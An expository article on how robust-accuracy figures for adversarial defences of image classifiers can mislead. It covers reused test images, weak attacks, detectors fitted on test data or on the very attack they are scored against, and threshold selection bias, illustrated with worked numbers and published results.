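# Pitfalls in evaluating adversarial defences: reused test data, reduced evaluations and comparisons across papers

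## What a reported robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet it can make the classifier label a photograph of a dog as a truck. Researchers have proposed many defences, which they usually judge by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the defended model still classifies correctly under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models listed for the most popular test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. That test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The models' robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%.

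Each reported robust accuracy is an estimate. Its reliability depends on which attacks the evaluators ran, which images they used, and how the defence's developers had already used those images.

### Attackers and their budgets

A claim of robustness applies only to a stated attacker, whose goal, knowledge and capabilities are defined by the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, since without one no experiment could clearly contradict the claim. The attacker usually aims to make the model output any wrong label. The attacker is also usually "white-box", which means having the model's code and weights, but not the random numbers that a defence draws afresh when it predicts. An adaptive attack is designed with this knowledge to defeat a particular defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider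 an evaluation without one to be of very limited use.

A perturbation budget ε defines the attacker's capability by limiting the size of the change δ to an image. The image is a list of colour values between 0 and 1, δ is a list of the same length, and a norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in δ, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδⱼ²), so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted budgets already common in the literature: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

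The two CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, each include perturbations that the other excludes. An image has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

### Attacks and defences

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search for a damaging change inside the budget. The attacker works out how the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, responds to each colour value. A small step then raises the loss, and a projection pulls the result back if it has left the budget:

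δ ← Π( δ + α · sign ∇L(f(x + δ), y) )

Here f is the model, x the image, y its correct label, α the step size and Π the projection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss.

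*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, and introduced AutoAttack so that users would not have to make such choices. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

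Some defences make random choices when they predict, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker samples these choices several times at each step and follows the mean gradient. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method, with the viewing angle of an object as the random element. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients when they attack randomised defences.

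On the defenders' side, adversarial training is the most studied method. It trains the model on attacked images, which Mądry and colleagues express as a contest between the weights θ and the attacker:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Purification cleans each image with a generative model before passing it to the unchanged classifier. A detector scores each input as natural or adversarial and may reject it. Rejection complicates the accuracy calculation because evaluators must decide whether a rejected image counts as a success and how many clean images the detector may reject.

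### The true value and the upper bound

Let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows. The true robust accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that an image from the population of interest keeps its correct label under every one of them:

R(f) = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for all δ in Δ ]

On n particular test images the same quantity becomes a share:

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

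The symbol 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An image therefore scores 1 only if no allowed change fools the model. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so an image that the model already gets wrong scores 0. This means robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of images classified correctly without any attack.

The minimum in that formula makes it hard to compute. One can estimate average behaviour by sampling a few thousand cases and taking the mean, but sampling fails for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random choice in a billion, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker will search for one deliberately. Exact checking is also hard. For networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values by zero, verifying robustness is NP-complete,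 which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximating the smallest change that fools the network is hard in the general case.

Robust accuracy can be computed exactly for some small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) expressed the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and solved it for every test image of one classifier of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved the model robust on the rest, so its robust accuracy on that test set is exactly 95.62%. Verification has improved since, but there is still a trade-off between precision and network size. In *Affine-Image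 Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the tightest family of methods for ℓ2 budgets as needing a prohibitive amount of computation beyond about 10,000 neurons, while methods that scale to millions of neurons give looser bounds. They demonstrate a method intended to balance the two on five networks for digits and CIFAR-10.

For most defences, then, evaluators run attacks. An attack proposes a particular δᵢ from Δ for each image. If it fools the model, the image is certainly not robust. If it does not, either the image is robust or the attack missed something. The measured robust accuracy Mₙ counts every survivor, whichever of the two explanations holds, and so

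Rₙ(f) ≤ Mₙ(f)

for any attack that stays within the budget. Adding another attack and keeping the worst result for each image can only lower Mₙ or leave it where it was. Proof methods err in the opposite direction, since they count only the images for which they find a proof. For one digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested, the two approaches nearly meet: the proofs guarantee 93.32%, and AutoAttack leaves 93.96%.

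The inequality holds only for the images tested. If those images happen to be unusually hard, Mₙ can fall below R, the value for the whole population. The inequality also assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same image. A randomised defence may withstand an attack on one run and fail on the next, so Croce and colleagues note that the definition of robust accuracy changes for such defences, and they exclude them from the leaderboard.

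A single adversarial example cannot refute a reported robust accuracy of 70%, because that figure means the model fails on 30% of the test images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, contrast this with a certificate for a particular image, which one counterexample does refute. Refuting the 70% figure requires an attack that makes the model fail on more than 30% of the test images.

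### What the test images are for

In machine learning, researchers fit a model's weights on training images and use validation images to make the choices that training leaves open, such as when to stop, which version to keep, or where to set a detector's threshold. They should use the test images only after making those choices, to score the finished defence.

This order is what licenses a step from the test set to the population. Suppose a share a of all images would survive the attack that the evaluators ran. If the test images are a random draw and had no influence on the defence, each of them survives with probability a, and Mₙ is right on average. Its typical distance from a is the standard error of a proportion:

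√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share and n the number of images. For p = 0.70 and n = 500 this gives √(0.21/500) ≈ 0.0205, or about two percentage points. Four times as many images would halve it.

None of this follows once the defence has used the test images, their labels or its scores on them. The formula still gives two points, and the reader cannot tell from that number that the formula's premise no longer holds.

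Unlike defenders, attackers may tune their method on the test images as long as they like without inflating the result. Every successful change they find within the budget is a real failure of the model, so the upper bound remains valid.

### Four ways for a figure to mislead

Test-set leakage raises reported robust accuracy. It occurs whenever test images, their labels or scores on them influence the defence. It includes selection bias, the inflation caused by trying several versions of a defence on the same images and reporting the best.

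A weak attack also raises the reported robust accuracy, sometimes by a lot. When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces such gaps to two compromises. The attacker maximises a smooth loss instead of the errors themselves, because an error is all or nothing and gives no gradient. The search may also fail to find the maximum of that loss.

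The loss that an attack maximises in place of the error can by itself greatly inflate the reported robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the usual losses are upper bounds on the error, and that raising an upper bound need not raise the error. Croce and Hein show a numerical failure on one CIFAR-10 model, whose outputs were so confident that rounding set almost the whole gradient to zero. The model still classified 79.67% of the images correctly under their PGD variant with the usual loss, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn that models may unintentionally be optimised to exploit such gaps in the attack in use, while the true risk stays the same. Their gradient-free attacks cut the accuracy of several defences of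 the time to near zero.

PGD is not always weak, though. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that on ImageNet, PGD typically gives a robust accuracy within 1% of that from RobustBench's full ensemble.

Sampling the test images can raise or lower the reported accuracy, and it is the only source of error described here that the standard error covers. In practice, these errors occur together. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results on a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images and omits the FAB attack. Its figures are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. Omitting an attack can only raise a score, while using a random quarter of the images may shift it by a similar amount in either direction, so we cannot tell how much each choice contributed to the difference.

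The fourth problem can arise without any error, because two sound figures may measure different things. They may use different budgets or norms, or define robust accuracy differently. RobustBench defines it over all allowed changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines it as accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack, which is an upper bound on the RobustBench quantity. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs that a proof method can certify, which is a lower bound. Figures may also have different denominators. Robust accuracy is a share of the full test set, whereas the attack success rate, as Jung and Szyller define it, is a share of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

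### An invented 70%

Suppose a paper presents a defence for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and reports that 350 of 500 test images survive PGD, a robust accuracy of 70%. The researchers compared several versions of the defence on those same 500 images and kept the best. To keep the sums simple, let all the versions be equally good in truth. Someone who could see everything would find these values:

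| Quantity | Value | Added by |
|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy on fresh images | 58% | – |
| Share of fresh images that survive the PGD attack | 65% | weak attack: +7 points |
| Average score of the best version, over many possible draws of 500 test images | 68% | selection: +3 points |
| Score on the 500 images actually drawn | 70% | sampling: +2 points |

The standard error is two points, so the last step is due to chance, and another draw could just as easily have produced 66%. The true value is twelve points below the headline figure, but a reader who takes the standard error for the whole uncertainty would put it in the high sixties or low seventies.

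Each remedy corrects only part of the error. A perfect attack on the same 500 images would lower the figure to 63%, which would still include the effects of selection and chance. Testing the defence on ten thousand fresh images with the old attack would give about 65%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, but this would still overstate robustness because the attack is too weak.

Suppose a second paper also reports 70%, for a rival defence at the same budget. Its authors used all 10,000 test images, tuned nothing on them and ran an attack that succeeded on every image that could be attacked within the budget. However, their 70% is the share of initially correct images that survive. The rival's clean accuracy is 90%, so its robust accuracy is 0.9 × 70% = 63%. The two published figures are equal, but the rival is seven points behind when both are computed over the full test set.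 Correcting the first paper's errors as well puts the rival five points ahead.

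## Detectors fitted on test images or on the attack they are tested against

A detector adds a second model to a defence, and most detectors learn from examples, so their developers need attacked images for fitting as well as for testing. Two detectors from 2018, whose set-up later papers have copied, are fitted and tested on images from the same benchmark test set, usually altered by the same attack. Reusing the test set and reusing the attack distort the result in different ways, and reusing the attack distorts it more.

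### How researchers build a detector

The developer starts with a trained classifier and a pool of natural images, and attacks each image to make an adversarial version of it. A feature extractor turns every natural and attacked image into a short list of numbers. The developer trains a simple model, often logistic regression, on these lists to tell the two groups apart, then runs this model on other natural and attacked images and reports how well its scores separate them.

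Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used features that estimate how many directions the data spread in around a point. Natural images should lie near a surface with few dimensions, whereas an attack may push an image in any direction. To compute local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at one layer of the network, they take the layer's outputs for image x and find its k nearest neighbours in a batch of natural images. With rᵢ as the distance to the i-th neighbour, the estimate is

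LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

If all k neighbours lie at almost the same distance, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. This happens in high-dimensional spaces, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Ma and colleagues count 26 layers in their CIFAR-10 network, which gives 26 features per image.

They also include a third version of each image, with random noise of the same size as the attack, and label it non-adversarial. Without that control, a detector could score well by responding to any disturbance, adversarial or not.

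Logistic regression combines the layer scores s₁ … s_L into one probability:

p(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ β_ℓ · s_ℓ))

Fitting means choosing the weights β, and these hold everything that this last stage learns about attacks.

To make a decision, the detector needs a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that score above it, and the false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of natural images that do. Sweeping the threshold from high to low traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and detections on the vertical one. The area under it, the AUROC, has a simple meaning:

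AUROC = Pr[ s(attacked) > s(natural) ] + ½ · Pr[ tie ]

for one attacked and one natural image drawn at random. A coin toss earns 50%, perfect separation 100%.

The attacks in these papers mostly predate AutoAttack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated small steps. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) search for a small change that is just enough to produce a wrong label.

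### The same images in fitting and testing

Testing a detector on the images it was fitted on doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. A detector that only stores its fitting images and their labels would score an AUROC of 100% on those images, but 50% on new ones, because it can only guess. The size of the error depends on how much the model can memorise. For a well-behaved model with d adjustable parameters and n independent examples, a standard approximation is that average log loss is d/n lower on the fitting data than on new data. For a LID detector with 26 weights and a constant, fitted on about 6,800 images, this gap would be only around 0.004. It can be far larger for a neural network or a random forest.

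Training and test sets can also share an image when its natural version falls in one and its attacked version in the other. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attacked the CIFAR-10 test images and recorded how strongly each layer's weights would have to change to fit an artificial label. They pooled these records for natural and attacked images and divided them into "train, validation, and test sets (40%-40%-20% split)". They trained their detector, a two-layer neural network, on the training and validation sets. On the test set, it reached an AUROC of 97.07% against C&W and 95.82% against PGD with a ResNet classifier.

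They describe splitting the data by record and don't mention keeping an image and its twin together. If the split ignored the pairing, about 80% of the scored records had a twin in the data used for fitting. This could lower the detector's score, because twins carry opposite labels and a detector that memorises one image might do worse on the other. But two attacks on the same photograph carry the same label, so having one in the fitting data and the other in the scored data would help the detector.

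LID scores can also be computed by comparing an attacked image with its own unattacked original. Ma and colleagues say that a new image's neighbours should come from the natural training images. In their experiment, however, they split the scoring images into batches of 100 and computed the features with the same algorithm as in fitting, which compares an attacked image with the natural batch it came from. Taken literally, this puts the original among the attacked image's possible neighbours, an advantage no deployed detector would have. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) defines the reference set for its LID scores as the correctly classified test images. An original is an unusually close neighbour of its attacked version, so including it changes the score, and logistic regression can exploit a shift in either direction.

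### Disjoint parts of one test set

Ma and colleagues trained their classifiers on the official training images and built the detector entirely from official test images. They discarded every test image that the classifier got wrong, then used 80% of the rest to fit the detector and 20% to score it. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was correct on 84.56% of the 10,000 test images, which leaves about 6,765 for fitting and 1,691 for scoring. They chose the number of neighbours k by cross-validation within the fitting images. On the scoring images, the detector's AUROC was 98.94% against C&W and 82.38% against FGSM.

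The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, uses fewer test images. At each layer it measures how far an image lies from the nearest class average, after allowing for the spread of the data:

M_ℓ(x) = max over c of −( f_ℓ(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f_ℓ(x) − μ_c )

Here f_ℓ(x) is the layer's output, μ_c is the average output for class c at that layer, and Σ is the shared covariance matrix. The averages and the covariance are computed from training images, but the weights that combine the layers are fitted on test images. Lee and colleagues "randomly choose 10% of original test samples" for this, which makes 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, and evaluate on the rest. They also use this 10% to choose the detector's other settings, such as the size of a small adjustment made to each input before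 measuring distances.

Craighero and colleagues cite both 2018 papers as the model for how they split their data. Their detector, ENAD, combines the LID and Mahalanobis scores with a third from a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the natural data. They take the correctly classified test images, add equal numbers of noisy and attacked versions, and split all of these into fitting, validation and scoring sets.

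Ma and colleagues state that no training step examined their scoring images, "so as to avoid cross contamination". This is a sound reply to the specific charge of leakage. If the scoring images had no part in any choice, the AUROC on them is an unbiased estimate of how well the finished detector separates new images from the same source under the same attack, even if the training and scoring images were both taken from a file called "test set".

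There is a good reason not to fit a detector on the classifier's training images. The classifier has already been trained on them, so its layers may respond to them differently than to new images, and a detector fitted on those responses could end up with weights that don't suit new images.

A defence fitted on 1,000 or 6,765 labelled test images has an advantage over one that used only the training set, so a comparison between them is uneven even if each score is sound. Anyone who later runs the finished detector on all 10,000 test images will also be scoring it on some of the images it was fitted on. If a detector catches 95% of attacks on those images and 90% on new ones, it would score 94% on the whole test set if 80% of the set was used for fitting, and 90.5% if 10% was.

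Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, avoided both problems by giving up only 2% of the classifier's training data. They withheld 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images, trained the classifier on the other 49,000 and fitted the detector on the withheld ones. They also used the 1,000 images to guide the classifier's learning rate and choose its final version, but they used the official test images only for scoring.

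### A controlled leak in a related task

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured a leak under controlled conditions in out-of-distribution detection. In that task, the detector must flag images from a class or source that the model never learned, and nobody attacks the images. Balachandran audited such a detector on a document benchmark and found an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The supposedly novel class had been in both the training data and the data used to fit the detector. Deleting it and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

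The controlled study used two network designs, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. In 20 leaked settings, the detector's fitting data included the class or group of classes it later had to flag. Each leaked setting had a clean match that used the same network and classes but left those classes out of the detector's fitting data. Another 12 clean settings took their novel images from other sources. The better of two standard detectors scored between 0.25 and 0.78 in the leaked settings and between 0.81 and 1.00 in the matched clean ones.

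The leak lowered the scores because these detectors learn only what is familiar. If they are fitted on the "novel" class, they treat it as normal. An adversarial detector like the one Ma and colleagues built receives labels with its leaked images, so leakage would be expected to help it. Balachandran also fitted a model with labels to the same data, and its AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 in both leaked and matched clean settings. The study therefore gives no estimate of how much the adversarial detectors gained from their test images. Its 40 matched settings are also far from 40 independent trials, because they rely on only four trained networks.

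Its design would work well for adversarial detectors, though. One could fit one copy of a detector on 1,000 test images and another on 1,000 withheld training images, then score both on the remaining 9,000 test images. Any difference beyond chance would measure the advantage of fitting on test images.

### New images, but the same attack at the same strength

Scoring a detector on new images does not test it against new attacks. If the fitting and scoring images both come from FGSM at one step size, the AUROC measures how well the detector identifies FGSM images at that step size. This supports the claim that the detector catches this attack, at this strength, when the attacker is not trying to evade it. A claim of robustness covers every change within the budget, and the AUROC can be far too high as an estimate of how well the detector handles all of them.

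A detector may succeed by learning a quirk of the dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined a detector that flags images with unusual weight on the later principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. It worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the borders of natural digits are almost always exactly black, while those of attacked digits usually contain faint specks. The detector would still have appeared to work if tested on ten thousand new digits under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on this measure between natural and attacked images. They could also evade the detector on MNIST by confining the change to the earlier components.

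Detection results also depend on the attack's strength. Ma and colleagues ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the label flipped and one that continued for a fixed 50 steps. With a detector fitted separately for each version, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.51% for the early stop and 99.78% for the 50-step run. The attack that goes further is easier to detect, so an evaluator who tests only the longer run will overrate the detector.

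Most headline tables in this literature also use a different detector for each attack, fitted on that attack. Ma and colleagues fitted one LID detector for FGSM, another for C&W and so on, and Lee and colleagues did the same in their main comparison. In practice, a defender would not know which detector to use. Both papers report a more realistic experiment, which fits a single detector on FGSM and tests it on other attacks.

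| Detector and source | Data and network | Test attack | AUROC, fitted on the test attack | AUROC, fitted on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small network | C&W | 98.94% | 93.32% |
| Dropout uncertainty, Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small network | BIM, 50 steps | 97.32% | 2.65% |
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | C&W | 95.84% | 93.90% |
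| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | DeepFool | 91.57% | 78.06% |
| LID, Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet | BIM | 96.89% | 55.82% |
| ENAD, Craighero and colleagues | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | BIM | 99.47% | 60.27% |
| ENAD, Craighero and colleagues | SVHN (house numbers), ResNet | DeepFool | 96.18% | 68.95% |

The table's rows are a selection, and some detectors transfer well to attacks they were not fitted on. The Mahalanobis detector loses only two points on C&W with a ResNet, and with a DenseNet it gains slightly, from 87.31% to 87.95%. Ma and colleagues took their own transfer results as a sign that adversarial examples from different attacks lie in regions with similar dimensional properties. But failures to transfer are hard to predict, and some are close to total.

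An AUROC of 2.65% means that the detector almost always ranks an attacked image as more natural than a natural one. Dropout uncertainty measures how much the network's output varies over repeated runs with random units switched off. Images attacked with FGSM tend to sit near a boundary between classes, where the output varies more. Fifty steps of BIM push an image deep into the wrong class, where the output varies less than it does for a natural image. The detector had learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, so it ranked the BIM images as more natural.

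Craighero and colleagues' results suggest why combined scores also fail. On their DenseNet, the middle layers separated FGSM images best, but the last layer mattered most for BIM, so weights fitted on FGSM emphasise the wrong layers for BIM. In the CIFAR-100 case in the table, the Mahalanobis score alone would have kept an AUROC of 98.11%, but the LID score fell to 31.45% and the ensemble reached only 60.27%. Craighero and colleagues call ENAD and their support-vector detector robust against unknown attacks because one or the other ranks highest in almost all settings, but a detector can rank highest and still fail to detect the attack reliably.

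Detector scores still depend on the attack used for fitting under the cleaner protocol of Cohen and colleagues. When they fitted detectors on withheld images attacked by FGSM, their version of the Mahalanobis detector scored 96.80% on FGSM but 68.87% on the elastic-net attack, which favours sparse changes. LID, however, scored higher on C&W (97.66%) than on FGSM (90.12%). All of these "unseen" attacks were also already published and designed to fool only the classifier.

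### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed attacker fools the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A better informed attacker knows the detection method but has to train a substitute detector on separate data and hope that the attack transfers. The best informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.

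Carlini and Wagner showed that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, just by using C&W in place of weaker attacks. One detector, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10. Against C&W, the best version they could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images. Another detector had caught 80% of an older attack's images with no false alarms. When its first stage was fitted and tested on C&W, it caught 62% on MNIST and flagged 37% of natural digits.

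None of the ten withstood the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. For detectors that are themselves neural networks, the method was to merge classifier and detector into one network G with an extra class for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_{N+1} = ( Z_D(x) + 1 ) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F contains the classifier's raw outputs and Z_D the detector's, which is positive when it raises an alarm. If the largest classifier output is positive, an alarm gives the extra class the highest score. An attack that makes the merged network G choose an ordinary wrong class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. One detector had caught 98% of C&W attacks on MNIST when the attacks did not take it into account. When the attack was run against G, it succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of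 the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The dropout-uncertainty detector was harder to evade, and it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples made with a merged objective of the same kind. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that the defence survives an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the uncertainty term varied too widely in scale for gradient descent to use, so they replaced it with an average loss over many random versions of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

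Carlini and Wagner judged this the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it made the average change needed for an attack five times as large, with an ℓ2 length of 1.1, which is still too small to see. That is more than twice the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 now standard on RobustBench, so the detector might show some robustness in an evaluation at that budget. We cannot tell how much from the average, since some changes may be far smaller than 1.1. Carlini and Wagner also aimed for a chosen wrong label, which usually takes a larger change than aiming for any wrong label.

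Developers of later detectors ran their own adaptive attacks, with reassuring results. Ma and colleagues added a penalty on the LID score to the C&W objective. On CIFAR-10 the attack failed on 95.7% of images when the detector used a single layer, and on all of them when it used every layer. In both experiments the penalty covered only the layer before the final output, so the attack on the full detector did not target most of what that detector measures. Ma and colleagues claimed robustness only to the ordinary, low-confidence form of C&W, which stops just past the class boundary, and they presented the detector mainly as a way to study adversarial examples.

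Cohen and colleagues attacked their detector with an objective that keeps the image's representation in the network's last hidden layer close to those of the training examples that most supported the original prediction. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that the method is robust in a white-box setting. But their attacker did not know the detector's parameters, and the objective did not include the detector's output. Given the dropout case, a one-point drop under a single substitute objective is weak evidence of robustness. Craighero and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, though they expected that fooling all parts of an ensemble at once would be difficult.

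### From detection scores to robust accuracy

An AUROC covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use, and does not measure whether the classifier was right. To compare a detector with other defences, the evaluator has to fix a threshold and count images.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The evaluator finds the threshold t that gives this rate α on natural images kept apart from the scoring images, because picking it by the test scores would be selection bias. Each scoring image then counts as robust if the classifier labels it correctly, the detector accepts it, and no allowed change produces an accepted wrong label:

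R_α = Pr[ f(x) = y, s(x) ≤ t, and for all δ in Δ: f(x + δ) = y or s(x + δ) > t ]

An actual attack again gives an upper bound on this value, if it targets both conditions and stays within the budget. The definition counts a rejected adversarial image as a success for the defence. If an attacker would be satisfied with getting legitimate images rejected, the stricter rule is to require that the image be accepted and classified correctly under every δ.

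Papers often publish only summary rates, and these can still give a range. Let c be the clean accuracy, g the share of correctly classified images on which the attack fools the classifier, and m the share of those adversarial images that the detector misses. If false alarms are equally common among the correctly classified images, the measured robust accuracy M satisfies

c · (1 − α − g·m) ≤ M ≤ c · (1 − max(α, g·m))

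At the lower end, false alarms and missed attacks fall on different images; at the upper end they overlap as much as possible.

The Mahalanobis detector shows how far this can be from the AUROC. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.84% against C&W for their CIFAR-10 ResNet. Their introduction gives 95.8% as the detection rate at 5% false alarms in the same setting. More probably it attaches the wrong name to the AUROC. The AUROC alone does not determine a detection rate, but one can estimate it by assuming that natural and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

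detection rate = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α) )

This gives about 79% at 5% false alarms and 55% at 1%. The ResNet's clean accuracy is 93.67%, and C&W fooled it on every image. The robust accuracy would then be between 69% and 74% at 5% false alarms, and about 51% at 1%. Even these figures are for an attacker who ignores the detector and can change the image by any amount.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, multiply a detector's miss rate by the attack's success rate to get the share of attacks that succeed undetected. Their detector looks for traces of an attack in the frequencies of the network's inner outputs. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with no robust training, the random-forest version of the detector missed 0.33% of AutoAttack images, 47% of DeepFool images and 40.67% of C&W images. Lorenz and colleagues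 conclude that AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 changes images so heavily that simple detectors catch it, and that it is therefore a poor guide to robustness in practice.

Their product leaves out false alarms, but one can recover the false-alarm rate from the published F1 scores. For equal numbers of natural and attacked images, F1 is 2T / (1 + T + α), where T is the detection rate and α is the false-alarm rate. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 6% for AutoAttack, 50% for DeepFool and 58% for C&W. A detector that flags half of the DeepFool images and half of the natural ones does no better than chance at telling them apart.

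Given the classifier's clean accuracy of 87%, the AutoAttack figures convert to a robust accuracy of about 81%. That would put an undefended network with a simple detector above the best model on RobustBench, which reaches 75.28%. For DeepFool, the same conversion gives between 3% and 44%. AutoAttack is designed to fool classifiers and does nothing to evade detectors, so the 81% measures how easy it is to detect an attack that wasn't designed to avoid detection.

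## Choosing thresholds, settings and checkpoints by their test scores

Test images can influence a defence even when its developers never train it on them. Developers have to choose a detector's threshold and often which layer it uses, the noise level for a defence that adds random noise to each image, and which checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, to keep from training. If they try several options, keep the one that scores best on the test set and report that score, they have used the same images both to choose the option and to evaluate it.

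*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls this biased parameter selection. Its example is an intrusion detector whose developers chose the threshold from a ROC curve computed on the test set. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware and network attacks, and found some form of improper access to data in 73% of them. They sometimes couldn't judge whether parameter selection was biased, because a paper did not describe its settings or how they were tuned.

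### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose a developer compares k settings that all have the same true accuracy p. On n test images, setting i scores p + s·Zᵢ, where s is the standard error and Zᵢ is roughly a standard normal variable. The best score exceeds p by s times the largest Zᵢ. To bound the average of that largest value, take any t > 0:

exp( t · E[max Zᵢ] ) ≤ E[ exp(t · max Zᵢ) ] ≤ Σ E[ exp(t · Zᵢ) ] = k · exp(t²/2)

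The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of k positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max Zᵢ] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k), so the expected excess is at most s·√(2 ln k). If the errors are independent, the expected excess approaches this bound as k grows, but the bound is rough for small k.

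If a developer tests 20 settings on 1,000 images and each setting has a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of each score is √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. The bound on the average excess of the best score over the true accuracy is 3.9 points. The exact average, if the scores are independent and normally distributed, is 1.87 standard errors, or about 3 points. The developer would therefore typically report 53% instead of 50%.

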